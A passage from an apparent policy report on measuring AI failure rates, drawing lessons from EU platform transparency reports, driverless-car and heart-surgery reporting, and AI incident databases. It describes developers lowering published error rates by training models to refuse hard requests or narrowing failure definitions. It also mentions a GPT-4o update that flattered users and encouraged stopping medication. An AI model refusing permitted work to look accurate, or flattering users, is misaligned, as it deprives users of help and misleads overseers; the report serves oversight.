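These actions enforce the platforms' own terms and make up most of their moderation. If a company can't give a consistent count of its decisions, readers have good reason to doubt an error rate calculated from them. The two sources also disagree about automation, since Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their decisions in the database as fully automated.

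Trujillo and colleagues conclude that the template standardised the structure of the reports but not how platforms interpret the terms. They recommend that software check each file for formatting errors before publication. The same software could easily also reject a set of rates as inconsistent as Snapchat's.

The European Commission was more positive in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). It wrote that people could now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms, but it didn't claim the same for error rates. It also correctly expected the new format to help expose mismatches with the database. Platforms published a second round of reports in August 2026.

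The DSA also requires independent audits, a safeguard that voluntary disclosure by AI developers lacks. Under Article 37, very large services must pay for an audit every year and publish the auditor's report within three months of receiving it. Zornetta (2026) considers these audits one of the law's most significant innovations, because critics have long seen platforms' transparency reports as public relations.

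Audits have not yet made the reports reliable. KPMG (2026) reviewed the published audits and found that results were steadily improving but that content moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult. Timing is part of the problem, because an auditor who sees a figure before publication could ask what it means. The accounting firm EY completed its second yearly audit of YouTube on 27 August 2025, according to Google, six months before YouTube published its recall of 0.15%.

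### Sampling what users see

Some platforms also voluntarily publish a measure that does not depend on appeals. Meta estimates the prevalence of violating content by having reviewers label samples of what people view on Facebook and Instagram. Because the samples include posts that nobody reported, reviewers can find violations that moderation missed. A developer would measure a chatbot's error rate on live traffic in a similar way.

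YouTube has published a similar figure, the violative view rate, since 2021. It samples views, has reviewers judge the videos, and estimates the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules. For the last quarter of 2020, that share was 0.16% to 0.18%. The figure is not directly comparable with Meta's, because YouTube combines violations of its different rules into one rate and Meta publishes a separate rate for each type. Each company also judges content against its own rules, so a platform that permitted more violence would have a lower rate even if it showed the same amount.

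Measured prevalence also depends on how reviewers grade content. On Instagram, the rate for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent increase of about half to changes in how the company trained reviewers and organised their work.

In the same post, from March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence. Its next *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% of views, down from 0.10–0.11%. Meta attributed the fall to language models that had closed gaps in its enforcement. That may be true, but if Meta also switched to measuring prevalence with AI in that period, the switch could explain some of the fall.

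EY audited Meta's enforcement figures in 2022 and found them fairly stated. OpenAI has reported less outside checking of its failure rates, but EY's audit is too old to cover the new reviewer training or the AI tools.

Prevalence does not measure wrongful removals, so a platform could bring it to zero by deleting everything. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) published the company's global precision, the share of removals that were correct, for the first time. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta also reported that about one removal in ten was wrong and that less than one in every 1,000 pieces of content was wrongly removed. Both statements can be true, but the first is far more useful to someone whose post was removed.

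Based on the global figure, up to 13% of Instagram removals could have been wrong, compared with 3% in the EU report. The global figure covers all countries and includes human decisions, which could explain the gap. Or Meta may have found more errors by looking for them directly than by waiting for users to complain. Meta didn't explain how it decided which removals were correct, so outsiders can't tell why the figures differ.

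In 2019, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that it publish precision and recall, and warned against relying on appeals alone. Davy recounts that Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although it already used the measures internally. Meta did not publish its first global precision figures until December 2025, two months before the first reports on the EU template were due.

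### What OpenAI will have to publish about ChatGPT

In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which made it subject to the DSA's strictest rules. Its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. ChatGPT is the only AI chatbot on the Commission's list of very large services that publish these reports, but the list also includes Google Search and Bing, which both show AI-written answers.

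OpenAI must publish its first report under the stricter rules within six months of designation, so by the end of February 2027, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. It must report the accuracy, precision and recall of its automated moderation, broken down by language. It must also assess systemic risks every year, undergo an independent audit and publish the results of both.

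The error rates that the DSA requires do not cover ChatGPT's answers. They apply to content moderation, which the DSA defines as action against illegal or forbidden material that users provide, whereas OpenAI's model writes the answers. OpenAI's error rate would include an automated system wrongly suspending someone's account, but not ChatGPT giving that person the wrong dose of a medicine.

The risk assessment is a more promising place for such a figure. OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", including risks to mental well-being, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that these systems could include ordinary chat. Davy suggests that regulators use risk assessments to press platforms for evidence that their safeguards work, such as precision and recall. For ChatGPT, that evidence could include how often it responds badly to suicidal users, the rate OpenAI left out in October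 2025, although the DSA does not specifically require it.

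## Failure rates published for driverless cars and heart surgery

The EU's reporting template for online platforms dates only from 2025. In 2014, California began requiring companies that test driverless cars to report failures, and New York State has published death rates for heart surgery since 1990. Both practices have run long enough to test the objection that developers would game a published error rate.

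### California's disengagement reports

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off a test car's autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Each year, companies had to describe the cause and setting of their disengagements and report how many miles each car had driven in autonomous mode. Readers could then rank the companies by miles per disengagement.

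The definition left companies much discretion. If a test driver braked because a cyclist wobbled, the company decided afterwards whether safety had required it. Google's self-driving project, now called Waymo, reported 341 disengagements in its first reporting period and 124 in 2016, although its cars drove further in 2016. The rate fell from 0.80 to 0.20 per 1,000 miles. In the same report, Waymo described its own process for identifying disengagements that "may have safety significance". The cars probably improved, but the rate also depended on how the company judged its drivers' decisions.

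The total also combined very different events, since a loose cable and a near miss with a pedestrian could each add one to it. According to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, 272 of the 341 disengagements were technology failures, which included broken wires and odd sensor readings. In the other 69, the driver took over for safety reasons.

Even California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described the old rule much more broadly than the rule itself was worded. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains changes made in 2026, says the old rule covered any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". Two honest companies could therefore have counted different things.

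Consistent counting would not have fixed the ranking, because case mix matters here too. Suppose a car needs a human to take over once every 10,000 miles on motorways and once every 500 miles downtown. A company that does 90% of its testing on motorways would report about 3,400 miles per disengagement. If the company did 90% of its testing downtown, it would report about 550 for the same car.

The reports also left out miles from simulations, private roads, testing in other states and any service running under a commercial permit. The California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

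The most worrying incentive was that a company could improve its ranking by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

### What California requires now

The DMV dropped disengagement reports in April 2026 because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) sets out what companies must report instead:

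- system failures, when a malfunction stops the car from driving reliably and a test driver takes over
- immobilisations, when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to drive or retrieve it
- hard braking during tests, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more
- crashes, whether the car was being tested or carrying paying customers
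- total miles driven

The braking rule requires the least judgement because the car's own instruments can measure whether an event counts. A company could still program its cars to brake just below the threshold, which would be dangerous when a car needs to stop quickly.

The system-failure rule gives companies more room to omit events. Companies had asked for it, arguing that they were reporting too many routine takeovers. But if a driver intervenes because the car has misjudged a gap in traffic, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and leave the event out. The new definition eliminates many uninformative reports but may also exclude some useful warnings.

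Before the immobilisation reports, the DMV knew about stalled cars only from news stories and social media, even though stalls had become common. In 2023, San Francisco's transport authority said that emergency calls probably revealed only a fraction of the stalls, since most of the reported ones happened late at night, when few people were around to notice.

### Crashes per million miles

A crash is harder to dispute than a driver's need to intervene. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has required companies to report crashes if automated driving was in use within 30 seconds of impact.

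However, since June 2025, NHTSA has required companies to report minor crashes only if they expect more than $1,000 of property damage, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information. These changes would have lowered the total even if every car had driven exactly as before, much as OpenAI's forecasts shifted when it changed its methods. Companies have had to report injuries and airbag deployments throughout, so those counts are safer to compare over time.

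Crash counts can also mislead if companies don't report how many miles their cars drove. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles had tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell. The federal rule doesn't require companies to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

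Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By Waymo's own analysis, they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020. The rates per million miles were:

| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All locations | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
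| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

The human crash rate in San Francisco is more than three times the rate in Phoenix, so a single national benchmark would make Waymo look better or worse depending on where its cars drove. Waymo instead builds its benchmark from police-reported crashes and traffic data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its own cars drive most.

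Finally, it raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. But the result doesn't depend on the correction, because Waymo's rate was also 82% lower for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and it made no such correction there.

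The rate also depends on which miles are counted. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Counting only miles with a passenger would nearly double its San Francisco rate, to about 1.3, still some 80% below the human benchmark. All miles are relevant to pedestrians, since an empty car can hit someone too. Passenger miles are more relevant to a city that wants to know how many injuries each robotaxi trip causes.

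Waymo still can't adjust the comparison for the time of day, though crashes are more frequent late at night. Its benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the 82% gap would probably be smaller if Waymo were compared with a sober, attentive person in a new car.

### What independent researchers found

Outsiders can check much of this. Waymo lists the federal report number of each crash it counts and the miles driven in each location, and it keeps a log of changes to its data and methods (Waymo, 2025). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, described the method in a peer-reviewed journal when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. However, Waymo itself supplies the mileage figures and the first reports of each crash.

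In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. They removed duplicates and events that weren't crashes from the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, which left 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% met that standard, including 64 crashes involving Waymo cars without a driver.

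Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, though the periods and methods differ.

The two analyses agree less about individual cities. Waymo's best result is in San Francisco, with 90% fewer injury crashes. But IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found only a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes there, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, though the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the San Francisco result. If people there report fewer minor crashes, human drivers look safer than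 they are. Both analyses support the conclusion that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do, but the ranking of cities would depend on which crashes one counts.

Teoh and colleagues also warned that nobody can keep coding crash descriptions by hand as fleets grow. According to the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA is planning a rule on how to assess driverless cars that would include measures for tracking safety outcomes.

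### New York's death rates for heart surgeons

Surgeons can turn away individual patients, which gives them finer control over their failure rates than car companies get from choosing where to drive. New York's heart surgery data are therefore a harder test of the objection that published rates can be gamed.

In 1989 New York's health department began collecting data on every coronary bypass operation, in which a surgeon routes blood around blocked arteries. It published death rates for hospitals in 1990. The newspaper Newsday sued for the surgeons' results and won, and death rates for named surgeons followed in 1991.

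The department knew that the best surgeons might receive the sickest patients, so it adjusted the rates. A statistical model used each patient's age, heart function and other illnesses to estimate the risk of death. Averaging those risks gave the death rate to expect at a hospital with that mix of patients:

risk-adjusted rate = (observed rate / expected rate) × state average

If 4% of a hospital's patients died, the model had predicted 5%, and the state average was 3%, the hospital's adjusted rate would be 2.4%. The adjustment would move its death rate from above the state average to below it.

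*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) followed 57,187 patients from 1989 to 1992. The share who died in hospital fell 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%, and the risk-adjusted death rate fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%.

About half of the adjusted improvement therefore comes from the model's estimate that patients had become sicker. The four rates imply that the average expected risk rose by about a third in three years. Surgeons may have taken on harder cases, but hospitals also had a new reason to record every illness, because each one raised the expected death rate. *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the recorded share of bypass patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991. The disease doesn't become that much more common across a whole state in two years. Some of the increase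 may have come from staff honestly recording illnesses they had previously left out, but even that would have made the surgery look better than it was.

### Did surgeons avoid the sickest patients?

Peterson and colleagues (1998), in *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly*, used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, so their results did not depend on the risk data that New York's hospitals recorded. Between 1987 and 1992, the share of bypass patients who died within 30 days fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally. The share of elderly New Yorkers who had the operation in another state fell slightly, from 12.5% to 11.3%, which is evidence against the concern that surgeons were turning patients away.

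Publishing the rates may not have caused the improvement. *Statewide Quality Improvement Initiatives and Mortality After Cardiac Surgery* (Ghali et al., 1997) found a comparable fall in deaths in Massachusetts, which had no public report cards.

Other researchers found signs of avoidance. Omoigui and colleagues (1996) reported in *Outmigration for Coronary Bypass Surgery in an Era of Public Dissemination of Clinical Outcomes* that New York's referrals to the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio had risen by 31%, and that these patients were sicker than the clinic's other patients. But a famous hospital can attract difficult cases for many reasons, so Peterson's statewide numbers are better evidence of how many patients left New York.

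Pennsylvania started publishing surgeons' results soon after New York. Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed Pennsylvania doctors for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*. Of the heart surgeons, 63% said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. The survey recorded doctors' impressions and did not count how many patients went without surgery.

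The most direct test is *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove and colleagues, 2003), which used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states before and after the report cards. It covered elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. It measured how sick patients were by hospital spending in the year before admission, which a surgeon couldn't change by filling in a form differently.

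After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. The chance of having a bypass within a year of a heart attack also rose by roughly 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. The extra operations went mainly to healthier patients, who gained little. Sicker heart attack patients had more heart failure and repeat heart attacks. Dranove and colleagues also found that hospitals and patients were better matched, but they concluded that, at least in the short run, the report cards had done more harm than good.

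Both sides can be partly right because they used different denominators. Hannan and Peterson mainly measured deaths among people who had surgery. That rate falls if surgeons turn away patients who are likely to die, even if no operation gets any better. Dranove and colleagues also counted the patients who were turned away.

Their study has weaknesses too. Past spending on hospital care is a crude measure of illness and a poor indicator of the state of someone's heart. The other states may have differed from New York and Pennsylvania in ways that changed over the period, and the data end only a few years after publication began. The study also estimates an average effect for two states whose report cards differed. Still, it followed the patients whom surgeons could have avoided, which is necessary for detecting avoidance.

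Jha and Epstein (2006), in *The Predictive Accuracy of the New York State Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery Report-Card System*, found that patients who chose a top-performing surgeon or hospital from the state's latest report had about half the risk of dying of those who chose from the bottom quarter. Few patients seem to have used the reports, since good results didn't increase a hospital's or surgeon's share of patients. But the surgeons with the worst results were much more likely than others to stop practising in the state.

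### How an AI developer could do the same

An AI developer can turn away hard cases more easily than a surgeon can, by training its model to refuse them. Take an AI system, A, that receives 90% easy tasks and 10% hard ones. It fails on 1% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones:

| What system A does | Requests refused | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0% | 1.9% |
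| Refuses half of the hard tasks | 5% | 1.5% |
| Refuses all of the hard tasks | 10% | 1.0% |

The error rate nearly halves although the system hasn't become better at anything. The effect can be large in practice, as it was for the smaller GPT-5 model on SimpleQA, though declining to answer was probably better there than guessing. A chatbot that refused to discuss medicines would make fewer medical errors, but its users would have to get their information elsewhere, perhaps from a worse source.

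A developer can also lower its published error rate by narrowing its definition of a failure. It might stop counting minor factual errors, as NHTSA stopped collecting reports of minor crashes. There can be good reasons for such a change, but the lower rate would not be evidence that the system had improved.

A developer can also choose which traffic to count. California's driverless car reports covered test driving but not commercial service. Similarly, an AI developer could publish an error rate for its chatbot but not for its coding agent, which can delete users' files, or it could measure errors only during school holidays.

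Case mix can mislead even when nobody is trying to game the rate. Compare system A with a system B that attracts more difficult work:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of easy tasks | 90% | 60% |
| Error rate on easy tasks | 1% | 0.8% |
| Share of hard tasks | 10% | 40% |
| Error rate on hard tasks | 10% | 8% |
| Overall error rate | 1.9% | 3.68% |
| Error rate on a shared mix (75% easy, 25% hard) | 3.25% | 2.6% |

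System B is better at both kinds of task, yet its overall error rate is nearly twice as high. A customer who compared only overall rates would choose the product that is worse for any mix of the two. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The last row removes it by direct standardisation, which weights both systems' error rates by the same mix of tasks. For system A this gives 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 10%, or 3.25%. Outsiders could reweight WildChat's failure rates by topic in the same way. New York's method, which divides observed failures by expected ones, would rank the systems the same way. If the two systems handled equal numbers of tasks and the expected rates came from their pooled results, its adjusted figures would be about 3.2% for A and 2.6% for B.

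Standardisation does not stop a developer from labelling easy tasks as hard to improve its results. Suppose system A handles 1,000 tasks, and its developer relabels 100 of the 900 easy ones as hard. Its error rate on "hard" tasks drops from 10% to 5.5%, because it mostly succeeds on the relabelled tasks. Its standardised rate drops from 3.25% to about 2.1%, which puts it ahead of system B. Recording more lung disease in heart surgery patients has a similar effect. Someone other than the developer should therefore decide which tasks are hard. A regulator could require every company to use the same classifier, and auditors could check a sample of its labels.

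### Which remedies worked

Definitions worked best when they described a physical event. Companies had much less room to dispute whether an airbag had deployed than whether a test driver had needed to take over. Some AI failures are nearly as clear, such as deleting a customer's database without permission. Sycophancy is less clear, so a fixed definition would also need a fixed set of graded examples to show which responses count as sycophantic.

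Risk adjustment also worked, within limits. Waymo's benchmark accounts for San Francisco's streets being more dangerous than Phoenix's, and New York's model kept hospitals from looking bad just because their patients were very sick. Neither can account for differences that nobody recorded. Surgeons who doubted that the model adjusted enough for the hardest cases still had a reason to avoid those patients. AI developers would have the same reason to refuse difficult requests if a standard formula sorted tasks only into easy and hard.

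In 2006, New York began leaving some of the hardest cases out of its published results. These were patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood. *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York Before and After Exclusion From Public Reporting* (Bangalore et al., 2016) found that more of these patients then had angioplasty, in which a doctor widens a blocked artery, and that fewer died. Medicine was improving elsewhere too, but the result suggests that public reporting had discouraged some doctors from treating such patients. However, the public can no longer see how well hospitals treat their sickest patients. For AI, publishing a separate rate for the hardest requests would be better than leaving them out.

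New York's report cards did not say how many patients each surgeon had turned away, so they can't show whether publishing refusals would have stopped surgeons from avoiding sicker patients. The case for publishing refusals comes from Dranove and colleagues, who could detect the avoidance only because they also counted patients who had no operation. A developer could do the equivalent by classifying the response to every request as an acceptable answer, a failure or a refusal. Graders should also check a sample of the refusals, because some are correct, such as refusing to help plan a murder, but refusing to explain a prescription is usually a mistake. Counting refusals would be much easier for a developer than for a hospital, since the developer's logs already contain the requests its model refused.

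Audits helped keep the figures accurate. New York's health department checked hospitals' data against other records and samples of patients' files, though the jump in recorded illness suggests that hospitals still had some room to code generously. In California, the DMV could punish a company that hid a failure. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a human driver knocked the person into its path. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never regained its driverless permit. An AI developer that misreports a voluntary error rate has no permit to lose, so an auditor would need some comparable penalty to enforce accurate reporting.

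## Incident databases and reports from users

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits over a single crash. Some AI failures are serious enough to examine one at a time too, so governments could ask for reports of individual failures instead of error rates. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief, recommends such a system and argues that governments could build it gradually without massive new spending. Such a system would also require reading far fewer ordinary conversations than grading random samples does. Several public databases already collect reports of AI failures, and people can learn a lot from them.

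### How the databases find and count cases

A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and editors. Anyone can submit a news article or other report, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated". Editors classify a risk that has not yet led to such an event as an "issue". Articles about the same event belong under one incident. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). By the end of July 2026 its incident numbers had reached 1,618 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

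The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, automatically searches the news for AI incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then picks out incidents and hazards (events that could lead to harm) and sorts them by country, sector, severity and type of harm. In mid-September 2026, the OECD listed more than 17,000 incidents and hazards.

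The OECD's total is about ten times as large, partly because it counts different things. One of its September entries, a warning from China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats, involved no failure of a particular system. Entries also differ greatly in size, and one in the AI Incident Database may cover a single person or hundreds.

Failures can enter a database years after they happen. In spring 2026, for example, the AI Incident Database (2026) added manipulated videos of Croatian public figures from 2023 and 2024. A monthly count of additions therefore depends partly on how much work the editors did that month.

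### Why a count is not a rate

The number of reported incidents depends on three things:

reported incidents = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

An incident database gives only the number of failures reported to it. To work out the failure rate, a reader would also need the number of uses and the share of failures that are reported.

That share depends heavily on journalists. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines 1,901 incidents, warns that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator, except Alphabet, Google's parent. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT and reporters watch it closely, so the count doesn't show that OpenAI's systems fail more often.

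Openness can also raise a company's incident count. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues 487 failures and related disclosures involving AI agents, cautions that its counts depend on who publishes. Companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible, so ranking companies by incident count could reward those that disclose less.

Harms that build up slowly rarely produce an event for anyone to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives growing dependence on a chatbot as an example. Other failures go unreported because the user is satisfied, as with the potentially disempowering conversations that Claude's users rated highly.

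Abraham and colleagues could test how well news-based counts follow real events because California requires companies to report every collision involving a driverless test car. They compared those reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The database had no incidents in 54% of months, although companies reported at least one collision every month. Some of the mismatch comes from scope, since the database also includes driver-supervised Teslas and incidents outside California. But driverless cars attract a lot of news coverage, and a bad chatbot reply in a private conversation is much less likely to reach a journalist.

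### When reports double and use triples

Suppose a database records 100 incidents involving a chatbot in one year and 200 in the next, while use grows from one billion conversations to three billion. If people report 1% of failures in both years, the failure rate has fallen by a third. But the share they report could also change:

| | Reported incidents | Share of failures reported | Total failures | Failures per million conversations |
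|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Year 2, same reporting | 200 | 1% | 20,000 | 6.7 |
| Year 2, people report less | 200 | 0.5% | 40,000 | 13.3 |
| Year 2, people report more | 200 | 2% | 10,000 | 3.3 |

The same 200 reports could mean that the chatbot became much safer or noticeably more dangerous, because the share of incidents that people report could plausibly rise or fall. As *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out, public interest in AI brings in more reports, but individual incidents may attract less coverage once AI becomes routine.

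Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate failures from use in a real case. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm when people in the United States sought support:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
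| Individual cases left after cleaning the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The researchers removed duplicates and articles about chatbots in general from the OECD's 77 entries for 2025, which left three cases. They estimate that bad responses rose by a factor of about 1.7 while use tripled, so the failure rate fell by almost half. A reader who counted the OECD's entries would conclude instead that the problem had grown nearly tenfold.

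The 60% and 33% are probably far too high. Mengesha and colleagues took their failure shares from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations, which don't measure ordinary use, and applied them to every company's chatbot. Their finding that use grew while the failure rate fell is more believable, though their simulation gave it only a 59% chance. They also relied on OpenAI's October 2025 figures for the share of users at risk. Without a developer's measurements, they would have had little more than the first three rows.

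### What a sample would miss

Reports are much better than samples for finding very rare failures. If a failure happens once in 100 million turns, a service with a billion turns a week produces about ten a week. A random sample of 100,000 turns has only a 0.1% chance of containing one. If one of those failures contributes to a death, a relative, lawyer or journalist may well find it.

Reports can also reveal failures that nobody thought to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) observes that this failure suited social media because it was widespread, easy to demonstrate and often funny. Reddit posts about people developing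 delusions over weeks of conversation did not bring as quick a response.

A narrower reporting system can pick up problems that people are less likely to share. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied feedback from healthcare staff at a large US hospital system who used AI to write appointment notes. The most significant risks came from errors about medication and treatment. A hospital can act on that by telling doctors to check every dose in the notes. But the researchers could not establish the absolute level of risk, which a hospital would need to judge whether the AI makes more mistakes than a doctor typing notes.

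### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identify seven choices that any such system has to make:

| Choice | Options | What the industries suggest |
|---|---|---|
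| Goal | Learning from failures or holding companies accountable | One system rarely does both |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, outsiders, governments | Collect from many groups, since each knows different things |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Share safety lessons widely, but security details can help attackers |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Include near misses |
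| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Require reports of severe harm and invite the rest |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Protect people who fear retaliation |
| What follows | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Investigate and spread the lessons |

The conflict between learning from mistakes and holding people accountable for them is the most relevant to AI. A pilot who expects a fine has a reason to keep quiet about a mistake. The US aviation regulator therefore lets NASA, which has no power over airlines, run a voluntary reporting system. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975.

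The US rail regulator copied the system, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join one, because the developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share information about their models.

Near misses are valuable because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If an AI agent tries to delete a company's database but lacks permission, that is a near miss, and the agent's developer could learn almost as much from it as from a successful deletion.

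Mandatory reporting can change companies' behaviour, but only if the rules are clear. Kesari (2023), as described by Wei and Heim, found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole.

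Wei and Heim did not weigh the benefits of reporting for AI against its drawbacks, so their review is more useful for deciding how to design a reporting system than whether to build one.

### Testing users' reports for patterns

Incident databases built from news reports combine incidents from thousands of systems. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which anyone affected by a single system can report problems with it. An administrator combines the reports as they arrive and decides in advance what pattern would trigger action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier model. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body. Developers know their systems best but could ignore bad results, while outsiders are more independent but often lack data and stable funding.

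Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out a statistical test for such reports. It looks for groups of people who appear in the reports more often than their numbers would predict. The test flags a group if there is strong evidence that

group's share of reports > *β* × group's share of users

where the administrator chooses *β*. Overrepresentation alone could just mean that a group complains more readily. The researchers therefore assume a limit, *b*, on how many reports the group files per real failure, compared with the average. A flagged group then experiences failures at least *β*/*b* times as often as the average user. With *β* = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, that is 1.4 times as often. The administrator can repeat the test after every report, because the threshold allows for repeated checks and for testing many groups at once.

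The researchers tried the test on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. One version of the test, with *β* = 2, flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk. The result is impressive, although the researchers knew which side effect to look for and the government had published how many people in each group were vaccinated.

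A trial on mortgage refusals was harder. No complaints existed, so the researchers simulated them from loan application data and looked for groups in which financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. In one simulation, applicants in worse financial health were the most likely to complain, and with *β* = 1.6 the fastest version of the test flagged groups whose real risk was on average only 5% above normal. A more cautious version found groups with 71% higher risk, but it needed about 1,700 complaints instead of 271.

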